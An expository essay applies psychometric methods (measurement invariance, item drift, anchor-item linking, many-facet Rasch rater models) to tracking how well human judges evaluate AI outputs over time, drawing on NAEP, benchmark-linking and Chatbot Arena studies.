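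A better rubric can prevent some of the trouble. Meredith notes that a factor with fewer than three measures can produce apparent differences in intercepts, and that adding measures can restore invariance. Researchers could rate formatting and tone as well as fluency and confidence, and treat the four ratings as a separate factor for polish, so that a rise in polish would no longer look like a rise in quality.

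### What happened with rising IQ scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose over much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and researchers have asked whether the ability behind the scores rose too. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five sets of results: original Dutch data from an adult intelligence test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993), plus reanalyses of two studies by other researchers. They found that invariance between the earlier and later cohorts was untenable. Some subtests, but not all, had uniform bias, meaning that people in one cohort scored higher than people in the other who had the same level of the underlying factors.

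The later cohorts answered more questions correctly, but the gains were not in the proportions that a rise in the common factors would produce. At least part of the gains must therefore have come from something specific to certain subtests, which total scores alone would not show.

The same thing could easily happen with judges of AI outputs. Suppose a test has four equally weighted parts, on invented references, arithmetic, reasoning and omissions, which all load equally on general evaluation ability, and the average total rises by 12 points in four years. If general ability had improved, each part should have risen by about 3 points. If the whole gain is in the part on references, people have probably just learned to spot invented references from years of using chatbots, and would be no better at catching a bad argument.

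Whether this counts as bias depends on what the researchers want to measure. Wicherts and Dolan similarly note that a difference that biases a measure of broad ability may be a genuine difference in vocabulary. For a publisher that employs people to check references, those 12 points would be real progress. A tracking study should therefore publish the results for each part, and report a single score for evaluation ability only if the parts change together.

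### Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Psychometricians disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. Meredith says that strict invariance is essential for "the practical user of tests", and Wu, Li and Zumbo call it necessary for treating a construct as comparable between groups, including the same people at different times. They argue partly from fairness, because a candidate's chance of passing can depend on how noisy the test is. Checking residual variance can also help with diagnosis. The residual contains specific abilities as well as noise, so a change in its variance may mean that something else has begun to influence the scores. If some judges in the later wave used AI tools that helped half of them and misled the other half, their average score might stay the same while the spread grew.

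Many researchers still settle for scalar invariance, and I think they have the better argument for trends in averages. Residuals average zero, so noisier scores make an average less precise but don't bias it. Strict invariance can also fail for harmless reasons. If researchers cut one part of a test from 40 items to 20, the error variance of its percentage score doubles, even if the items are just as good. Meredith's position is less rigid than the word "essential" suggests. He considers either strong (scalar) or strict invariance desirable for scientific purposes, and he calls all the levels "idealizations" that nobody can finally establish in practice.

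A reasonable policy would require at least partial scalar invariance for statements about average ability, and strict invariance for decisions about individual judges. If only the residual variances differ, researchers can still publish the trend, but they should look for the reason first.

Invariance between broad groups also doesn't guarantee invariance between their subgroups. Meredith warns that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when researchers further divide them by age. Similarly, a test of judges might be invariant between 2026 and 2030 overall but not among doctors, if their work had changed more than other people's.

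### Invariance in AI testing

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to AI models, mostly to ask whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in a machine. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses Meredith's definition to argue that they often don't. Human averages on one personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The test words some questions in the opposite direction and reverses their scores, so a model that always answers 5 scores 5 on some questions and 1 on others. If the two kinds are equally common, the model's average is 3, which looks like a human average even though the answers don't reflect any personality.

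In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models a test of cultural values and varied the topic and the role the model had to play, and for some models also the language and the randomness of the output. The models kept roughly the same order, but their absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Human judges might likewise keep the same order from one wave to the next while all of them became much better or worse, so a stable ranking of judges is not evidence that their ability has stayed the same.

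Comparing people with models is a different problem from comparing human judges across years. A quality measured in people may not exist in models at all, and Sühr and colleagues compare assuming that it does to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. People clearly could evaluate written work in 2022 and will still be able to in 2030, but how particular tasks reflect that ability may change as people gain experience with AI and models make different mistakes. Some tasks should change less than others, so partial invariance is a realistic goal for a study of human judges, whereas a test given to both people and models may have no part that works the same way in both.

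## Item drift and the use of unchanged items to link years

An unchanged item can become easier or harder over the years. Psychometricians use the term item drift for a change over time in an item's difficulty, or in how well it separates strong judges from weak ones, that does not come from a change in the judges' ability. Park, Lee and Xing (2016), in *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*, trace this definition to Harvey Goldstein (1983). Goldstein (2004), in *Measuring educational standards*, describes an early case in which Start and Wells compared results on one reading test from the late 1940s to the early 1960s. Scores seemed to have fallen, but the curriculum and everyday language had changed, so the test might have become harder.

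Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988), in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, measured drift in a physics test for American college applicants. Over ten years, some questions became steadily easier or harder relative to the others, depending on their topic, as schools changed what they emphasised. Bock and colleagues found no drift in how well the questions separated strong candidates from weak ones.

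### Why items made from AI outputs drift

Items made from AI outputs could drift faster than physics questions because some contain facts that go out of date. An answer that names a country's prime minister may be right in 2026 and wrong in 2028. If nobody updates the answer key, the best-informed judges will be marked wrong, and the item will seem to have become harder. School tests also go out of date. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the country. Its first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included slide-rule computation, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) Long-Term Trend Symposium* (2017).

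Telltale flaws can also become common knowledge. For example, years of news stories about lawyers citing cases that don't exist have probably made invented references easier to spot.

Answers leak when people publish or discuss a test. A judge who asks a chatbot about an item may get the answer because the chatbot was trained on that item. Leaks are hard to prove, though. Krause (2012), in *Assessment of Item Parameter Drift of Known Items*, studied a calculus exam that an American university gave to about 3,000 students over two years without changing the questions. Three questions became easier, but Krause could not separate leaks from other causes.

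Judges who take part in several waves may remember items. Researchers can estimate this effect by comparing returning judges with similar new judges who see the same items. Common knowledge, leaks and memory all tend to make items easier, so drift will probably lead researchers to overestimate judges' ability more often than underestimate it.

### The NAEP reading anomaly

An item's surroundings can also change its difficulty. On NAEP's 1986 reading test, 9- and 17-year-olds scored much lower than in 1984. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, as saying that if the falls were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Scores for 13-year-olds and in other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen similar falls.

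In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the anomaly. They could not rule out the changes NAEP had made to the test since 1984, and they had no data to estimate their effect.

A panel appointed by the Education Department also blamed the test for the decline, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high, because stricter graduation rules might have led weaker 17-year-olds to drop out. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard University, dissented. She thought the decline was real and partly blamed the move away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, argued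 that curricula do not change that fast.

In 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of its reading test to samples of pupils. Because the pupils came from the same year, any large difference between the results on the two versions had to come from the test. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading ability had fallen only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they thought the large falls in scores probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

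In a later history for the National Assessment Governing Board, Haertel wrote that the causes may never be fully understood. He attributed much of the trouble to changes in where questions appeared in the test booklets and to the effects of questions on one another.

A study of judges could go wrong in the same way even if no item changes. If an item comes fifth in one wave and fiftieth in the next, judges will be more tired when they reach it the second time. A subtle error may also be harder to notice after ten blatant ones. Researchers therefore have to keep the instructions, order, interface and time limit the same as well as the items. If something has to change, they can run the old and new versions side by side for one wave. NAEP did this again in 2004, when it replaced reading passages about outdated issues, and the two versions' results differed by only a few points.

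### Linking two waves

Items that judges evaluate in more than one wave can put the waves on a common scale. Such an item is an anchor item, and the method is common-item linking. The analyst first fits the Rasch model to each wave separately and sets the average judge's ability to zero each time. An item's difficulty is then its distance from that wave's average judge. If the item has not changed but the judges have become weaker, it will lie further above them. In symbols,

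b₂ − b₁ = μ₁ − μ₂

where b₁ and b₂ are an unchanged item's difficulties in the two waves, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the judges' average abilities on a common scale. A rise in the anchors' difficulty therefore means an equal fall in the judges' ability. Here is an example with four anchors:

| Anchor | Difficulty, wave 1 | Difficulty, wave 2 | Shift | Shift beyond 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
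| B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The average shift is 0.6 logits, but three of the anchors shifted by 0.4 and only D raises the average. The simplest explanation is that the judges lost 0.4 logits of ability and that D also became 0.8 logits harder, perhaps because a fact in it went out of date. The analyst can either drop D or use the median, and both give a shift of 0.4. On an item with a difficulty of zero in wave 1, the average judge's success rate has therefore fallen from 50% to 40%, rather than to the 35% implied by the raw average.

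Analysts can also use the link to measure how much harder the new items are. If a newer model's outputs have an average difficulty of 1.0 logits in wave 2, the analyst subtracts 0.4 to get 0.6 on the wave 1 scale. If the older model's outputs averaged zero on that scale, outputs have become 0.6 logits harder and judges 0.4 logits weaker. Together, these changes lower the average judge's success rate on a typical current item from 50% to 27%.

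The unchanged questions used to link years can give different estimates of progress. Park and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 21 questions that American eighth-graders answered in 1999, 2003 and 2007 as part of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. With average ability set to zero in each year, the questions were on average 0.34 units easier in 2007 than in 1999. More than half of that change came from one question. An average pupil's estimated chance of answering it correctly rose from about 32% in 2003 to 92% in 2007, probably because the question changed or there was a problem in the data. The median change across the 21 questions was only 0.16 units, so an analyst who linked the years by the mean would report about twice as much progress as one who used the median.

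Examiners can also link tests through markers who work in both years. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* examines this approach. A study of judges can't rely on it, because the study is trying to measure the judges' ability.

### Finding the anchors that drifted

To find drifting anchors, analysts usually compare each anchor's leftover shift with its standard error, which depends heavily on the number of judges. In Stahl and Muckle's simulations (*Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, 2007), the standard error of an item's difficulty was about 0.17 logits with 200 test-takers and 0.07 with 1,000. The standard error of a difference between two waves is √2 times as large, or about 0.24 and 0.10. With 200 judges in each wave, D's drift of 0.8 would stand out, but a drift of 0.3 would look like chance.

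When each item has very few responses, only very large drift can be detected. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) analyses data from an online tutoring system in which the median question had about five answers per period. With so few answers, a change in a question's success rate between two periods would be detectable only if it were as large as a rise from 50% to 92%.

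Mistakes in the link can also make stable anchors look unstable. If the analyst uses the raw average of 0.6 in the example, A, B and C all seem to have become 0.2 logits easier, and D's drift shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6. Stahl and Muckle simulated tests in which 10%, 20% or 50% of the items drifted. When all the drifting items became easier, the stable ones seemed to become harder, but this false drift looked significant only when half the items had drifted. Stahl and Muckle recommend plotting the shifts, because stable items all show nearly the same false drift.

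Analysts need drift-free anchors to find out which anchors have drifted, as Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) explain in *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning*. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), which compares two groups of students on 13 exam questions, warns that the choice of anchor strongly affects which other questions appear to differ between groups.

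Robust linking gives outliers less influence, so the good anchors don't have to be chosen in advance. Minimising the squared distances from the anchors' shifts gives the mean, 0.6, while minimising the absolute distances gives the median, 0.4. A more extreme rule is to use the shift that matches the most anchors, which is also 0.4. Engels and colleagues compared five approaches on simulated data. The best approach estimated each item's drift but shrank small drifts towards zero, and robust linking came second. Methods that assumed every anchor was unchanged did worst when the drifts did not cancel out.

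All the successful methods assume that most anchors are stable. The four anchors' measured difficulties would be the same if the judges had lost 1.2 logits of ability and A, B and C had each become 0.8 logits easier. This would be plausible if A, B and C all contained invented references and D contained a different kind of error. Agreement among anchors is good evidence that they are stable only if they are unlikely to drift for the same reason.

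### When linking fails

If all the anchors drift by the same amount, an analyst cannot detect it from the answers alone. For example, if the answer key leaks and every anchor becomes 0.5 logits easier, the analyst will conclude that the judges have improved by 0.5 logits. Recruiting more judges will make this estimate more precise but will not correct it. Engels and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, analysts cannot distinguish drift from a change in the test takers.

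Goldstein therefore argues that there is no purely objective statistical way to measure changes in standards. Someone has to judge that the common items have kept their meaning and still relate to the rest of the test as they did before. He would rather study relative changes, such as a widening gap between two groups. A tracking study could follow this advice by measuring whether doctors have improved relative to lay judges at evaluating medical answers. Drift that affects both groups equally wouldn't distort this comparison, but the comparison can't show whether both groups are falling behind the models.

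Goldstein is right that the assumption requires judgment, but researchers can gather evidence to inform that judgment. For example, they could have judges evaluate extra items in the first wave, lock those items away and release a few in each later wave. If the regular anchors become easier and the locked items do not, leaks or memory are the likely cause. This comparison would miss flaws that had become common knowledge, because they would make both sets easier. Pairs of models kept unchanged between waves could provide another kind of anchor.

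Some tests seem to stay stable for a long time. *Invariance and Item Stability* reports correlations of 0.967 in mathematics and 0.976 in reading between item difficulties estimated 7 to 20 years apart. But these correlations would be just as high if every item had become easier by the same amount.

Anchors can also become too easy to be useful. In the Rasch model, the information from one answer about the gap between judge and item is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct verdict. The information is 0.25 when the judge has an even chance of being correct. It falls to 0.045 when the judge is 3 logits above the item and succeeds 95% of the time, so researchers need about 5.5 times as many answers for the same precision. Many of the remaining mistakes may also be careless slips, which are weak evidence of ability.

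Replacing old anchors is also difficult. NAEP published some of its questions after each early round and never used them again. The shrinking pool of old questions was one reason for its redesign in the 1980s. The Governing Board dropped NAEP's long-term science trend after 1999 because the questions were seriously out of date and it was unclear how to create comparable ones.

Researchers can instead replace anchors gradually, so that one set links 2026 to 2027 and another links 2027 to 2028, but each link adds error. With 200 judges in each wave and four anchors, the standard error of one link is about 0.24/√4, or 0.12 logits. If the errors are independent, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.12 × √9, or 0.36 logits, so a measured fall of 0.4 logits could easily be due to chance. Using 16 anchors per link would halve the standard error.

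Adding more anchors would not reduce the error from drift that is always in the same direction. If each set of anchors becomes 0.05 logits easier between waves, the judges will seem to gain 0.45 logits over nine links. Researchers can limit this accumulated error by keeping some anchors for the whole study and linking the first wave directly to the last, provided those anchors stay informative and do not drift.

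Even large international tests have substantial linking errors. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* estimates how 15-year-olds' mathematics scores in Germany changed between 2012 and 2015. Its estimates range from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 2, depending on the link items, the linking method and whether the analysis corrects for the move from paper to computers. The originally reported change was a fall of 8 points with a standard error of 5.4, which combines 4.1 from sampling pupils with 3.5 from the items. A tracking study that reported only the sampling error would make its trend look more certain than it is. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty from linking by repeating the link with many plausible sets of item difficulties and carrying the full spread of results forward.

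### Putting AI benchmarks on one scale

Similar linking can measure the models' progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each AI model like a test-taker and each benchmark like an item. They predict a model's score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

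Early models score zero on FrontierMath, and recent ones would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, so neither benchmark can compare the two groups. Models that have taken several benchmarks make the comparison possible by connecting the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer. As with judges and items, adding the same number to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0. They also fixed its α at 1.

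The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gain of 10 points. On a benchmark with the same α and a difficulty of 2, it predicts 40% and 66%, a gain of 26 points from the same increase in capability. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The research group Epoch AI applies the method to newer results in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

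A tracking study could plot judges' results against this measure of capability instead of the calendar year. If errors in models' outputs became 0.8 logits harder to find with each unit of capability, progress of 0.55 units a year would make them 0.44 logits harder to find each year. Judges would have to improve by that much each year to keep the same success rate, and twice as fast if progress doubled. Such an acceleration would be hard to detect quickly. In simulations without any acceleration, Ho and colleagues' detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

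The scale also has weaknesses as a measure of capability. A single number can't describe a model that is strong at some things and weak at others. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark but often worse on one involving images. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models score so low on them. Some of the scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways, a problem similar to NAEP's changing test conditions. Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, which makes them easier for later models.

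The scale's biggest limitation for a study of judges is that it measures how well models perform tasks, not how hard their mistakes are to find. Two equally capable models could differ greatly in this respect if one flagged uncertain answers and the other worded every answer confidently. Researchers would have to test several models at each level of capability to learn whether capability predicts how hard a model's outputs are to judge.

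## When the judges' standards move

Anchor items let researchers measure judges against outputs that stay the same. Most AI evaluations instead use judges' ratings to measure the outputs, so a change in the judges can look like a change in the AI. For example, if judges expect more every year, an unchanged model will seem to get worse.

### Severity and drift

Severity is a rater's stable tendency to give lower scores than other raters give to the same work. Medical examiners call severe raters hawks and lenient ones doves. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) estimated severity from 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates in a British clinical exam. Two examiners marked each candidate on every task, so the candidates' ability could not explain a difference between the two marks.

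Severity is separate from discrimination, like the cut-off in signal detection theory. A judge who gives every essay two points less than the other judges do still ranks the essays just as well.

Raters seem to know little about their own severity. *“On the same page”?*, a study of examiners in general practice, gave them feedback on their marking and found no evidence that differences in severity shrank. The examiners' estimates of their own severity were inaccurate, and became more so after the feedback. Researchers who track judges' standards over time therefore can't just ask the judges whether they have become stricter.

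Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater scores, usually in severity. It can happen within a single exam. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports that examiners gave the same recorded performances about 6% lower scores when they saw them late in a sequence. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay scorers who became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the total effect was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. People who vote on chatbot answers have no scoring guide, so they could easily drift further.

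### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual way to correct for severity is the many-facet Rasch model, which adds a term for the rater to the Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives a piece of work the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. Here θ is the quality of the work (not the rater's ability), δ is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to get from the score k−1 to k. These last four are in logits.

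Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and both δ and τ_k are zero. A rater of average severity (α = 0) choosing between the two scores gives the higher one 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time. The average rater would also give the higher score 50% of the time to an answer one logit worse, so a single rater's scores can't show whether the rater is severe or the work is poor.

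Sachdeva and Boudol used the model to compare AI raters with people on a scale for measuring hate speech. Among 33 AI models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), meaning a comment had to be more hateful to get a high score from them. A company that replaces its AI judge with a newer version may therefore get different scores for the same outputs.

The basic model gives each rater one severity for the whole period. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes two ways to account for change over time. One adds a term for each date that applies equally to all raters, so it captures the average drift but not which raters drifted. The other gives each rater a separate severity at each date. Uto's version of the second approach assumes that a rater's severity is probably close to its value at the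 previous date, and it estimates how much each rater tends to move. This makes the estimates more precise when raters drift gradually.

The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally good at telling strong work from weak. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes this as assuming that every judge is competent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, drop this assumption by multiplying the right-hand side of the formula by a number that is larger for more discriminating raters. With a multiplier of 1, a rater of average severity gives the higher score to a good answer (θ = 1) 73% of the time and to a bad one (θ = −1) 27% of the time. With a multiplier of 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the ratings carry little information. Mignemi and colleagues also let discrimination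 change as a rater works through a sequence, because raters can learn or get tired. A study of evaluation ability needs the multiplier because a model with severity alone can't be used to detect a decline in judges' ability to tell good answers from bad.

### Rating old work again

In trend scoring, raters rescore work that other raters scored at an earlier date. If the later raters give the same work lower scores, they are stricter, and analysts can correct for this when comparing years. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide reading and writing test in which raters rescored the first year's work before analysts linked the second year to the first. Anchor items could serve the same purpose in a study of AI outputs.

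*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the choice of old work to rescore can make drift appear where there is none, or hide real drift. Suppose raters accept 75% of a model's answers. Because they are not perfectly consistent, a second, equally strict rater accepts 90% of the answers that the first accepted and 30% of those that the first rejected. If later raters with the same standard rescore a representative sample, they will also accept 75% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%).

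Now suppose the researchers pick equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers so that they have plenty of both. The first raters accepted 50% of this sample and the later raters accept 60%, so the later raters look more lenient although nothing has changed. If the first raters had accepted 90% of the sample, the later raters would accept 84% and look stricter.

Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by having two people rate some of the work at the first date. Analysts take the answers that the first rater gave a particular score and compare the second rater's scores for them with later raters' scores. In the example, the second rater accepted 30% of the answers the first rater had rejected, and the later raters also accept 30%, so there was no drift. This only works if researchers plan for the second rating in the first wave.

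### Why raters must overlap

If no rater scores outputs from both periods, it is impossible to tell whether a change in scores comes from the raters or the outputs. Suppose reviewer A gives an AI system an average of 7 out of 10 in March and reviewer B gives it 6 in August. The system may have got worse, or B may be stricter. If A also rates the August outputs and gives them an average of 8, then B is two points stricter than A and the system has improved by one point.

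The overlap can be indirect. Raters A and B can share one batch while B and C share another, as long as a chain of shared batches connects all the raters. The raters must also get comparable work. If B always gets the longest conversations, B will seem stricter than they are.

Overlap can't reveal a drift that all raters share. If A and B both became one point more lenient between March and August, A's average would rise from 7 to 8 with no improvement in the system, and the gap between A and B would not change. Some raters would have to score the March outputs again in August to detect the drift.

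### An improving agent and a stricter reviewer

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found that adding a new reviewer hid almost all of an AI system's progress. The system interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, using a checklist that covered things like interruptions, delays and sound quality. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored about half of each batch from then on. A third reviewer took part in only one batch.

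On the same batches, reviewer B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below reviewer A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Scores therefore depended far more on who scored an interview than on when it took place.

The raw scores were flat, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for the reviewers and smoothing out noise between batches, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations from late March to 10 August. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but Reviewer B's arrival pulled the average down by 0.34, so the raw score rose by only 0.13. Reviewer A's own scores also rose by 0.124 a month, a trend that needs no adjustment for severity.

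A single severity score for each reviewer would have been misleading. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays, where reviewers have to decide how long a pause is too long, but the two nearly agreed about whether the video froze. B was more lenient about the worst problems, flagging critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for A.

The gap between the two reviewers' overall scores varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, more than chance would explain, so severity was not quite constant. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish a drift shared by both reviewers from a change in the agent. They have some outside evidence of improvement, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month from May to September relative to tickets about technical issues. But the mix of applicants also changed over the summer,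 which could have affected both the scores and the complaints.

The reviewers' overall impressions of the interviews, rated from 1 to 10, showed no clear trend even though the checklist scores rose. The checklist may have left out something that mattered, or the reviewers may have come to expect more from the agent as it improved. Rising expectations would probably affect the checklist scores less, because the checklist covers specific problems.

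### Unchanged models, harsher votes

Chatbot Arena provides much more evidence that expectations rise. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) investigated whether the users had changed instead. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, compare answers from two models, and vote that one is better, that they are tied, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

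Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model's version changed. Each model was a dated release, such as gpt-4-0314, or had fixed published weights. The researchers compared votes only with other votes on the same pair of models, so new, better models could not directly affect the result.

For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

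Meanwhile, the models on the site became much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Judging by this share alone, the models had not improved in 15 months.

The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half were on pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less. The estimate of the long-run trend therefore depends on linking many short, overlapping comparisons, like a chain of anchor items. For the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

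### Prompts, models and the website

A frozen model still writes a new answer to every prompt, so the rise could have other explanations. People may have asked harder questions as they learned what AI could do, companies may have changed how they ran the models, and Arena changed its website many times. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways to test these explanations. The rise was positive in all of them and statistically significant in all but one. That analysis, which used only prompts that recurred very often, had few votes. The table gives some of these results and those for individual voters.

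| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All pairs of frozen models | 1.71 |
| 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Adjusted for prompt language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with fixed published weights only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
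| Adjusted for every change to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Answer length is a check on how companies ran the models, since new hidden instructions or a lower length limit would often change it. This check would miss a change that made answers worse but no shorter. However, the rise was at least as large for models with published weights, which a secret update to a commercial model can't explain.

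Harder prompts are the most serious alternative explanation. The vote records contain no text, so Chen and colleagues could only use labels such as "complexity" and "problem-solving", and two prompts with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty. They estimated that if unrecorded features of the prompts were related to the date as strongly as the recorded ones, all features together would have to explain 23% of the variation in votes to account for the whole trend. The recorded features explain about 2%. If all features together explained 10%, the rise would shrink to about 1 point a month. Harder prompts could therefore account for a good part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

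### The same voters became harsher

The rise was just as large when Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves, which suggests that it didn't come from sceptics replacing enthusiasts among the website's voters. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. "Voter" here means a network address, so some may be households or offices.

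Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" on the same pair. They couldn't have picked up this standard by voting on Arena, unless they had voted before from another address. They may have picked it up by using other AI systems, but the records don't include such use. The effects of date, experience and time of arrival are also hard to separate in any study of this kind.

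### Removing the drift

If all voters apply a rising standard to all models, the drift in votes on some models should predict the drift on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with many votes. Seventeen had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and a company tracking only one of them would have concluded that its model was getting worse. For each model, they estimated each month's drift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

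Suppose a frozen model's share of "both are bad" votes goes from 15% to 25% over six months, while the share for other frozen pairs rises by 8 points. Only 2 of those 10 points are then specific to the model. The method removes any change the pairs share, including the effects of harder prompts and higher standards, so it doesn't show which of them caused the drift.

Developers have the same problem when they train a model on people's judgments of whether answers are acceptable. People might have accepted an answer in 2023 that they would have rejected in 2024, so a data set covering both years combines two standards. Whether to correct for this depends on the purpose. If people now need better answers because they use AI for more demanding work, developers should train on the newer standard.

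### Whether voters' ability changed

When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The stronger model won 66.5% of these decisive votes on average, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the full 7.4 months, the 95% confidence interval allows for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction. In the same period, verdicts of "both are bad" became about 14 points more common. If each voter picks the answer that seems better, a share of 66.5% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, and a change of 1.9 points corresponds to a change in d′ of about 0.07. This suggests that voters' ability to tell which answer was better stayed roughly steady while their standard rose.

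The stronger model's share fell 9.4 points in the first months after May 2023, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its May level. The early fall may mean little, because those months had few votes and few models. It could also mean that voters became less attentive or that some answers became harder to tell apart. The evidence for steady discrimination therefore covers less than eight months.

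Even for 2024, the flat line is weaker evidence about ability than it seems, because Arena has no ground truth. The "stronger" model is the one voters preferred overall, so if confident mistakes fooled everyone, the share could stay constant while voters kept choosing wrong answers.

Fewer votes are decisive as judges' standards rise, which can also change the stronger model's share of them. Suppose 70 out of 100 votes are decisive at first and the stronger model wins two thirds of them, or about 47. Later, 14 of the 70 become "both are bad". If two bad answers are hard to rank, those 14 votes may have been close to coin tosses, with 7 going to each model. Removing them would raise the stronger model's share to 71%. If the share stayed at 67% instead, voters would have become slightly worse at ranking the remaining answers. Chen and colleagues note that a higher threshold leaves the share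 unchanged only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that remain.

Rising standards can change a leaderboard even when preferences between models stay the same. Chen and colleagues calculated ratings by counting each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. In the example, judges who make a choice prefer the stronger model two to one. If 70 of 100 votes are decisive, that model scores 61.7% and leads by about 83 rating points. If only 56 are decisive, it scores 59.3% and leads by about 66. Leaving out the undecided votes avoids this effect, and doing so hardly changed the overall ratings in this data set.

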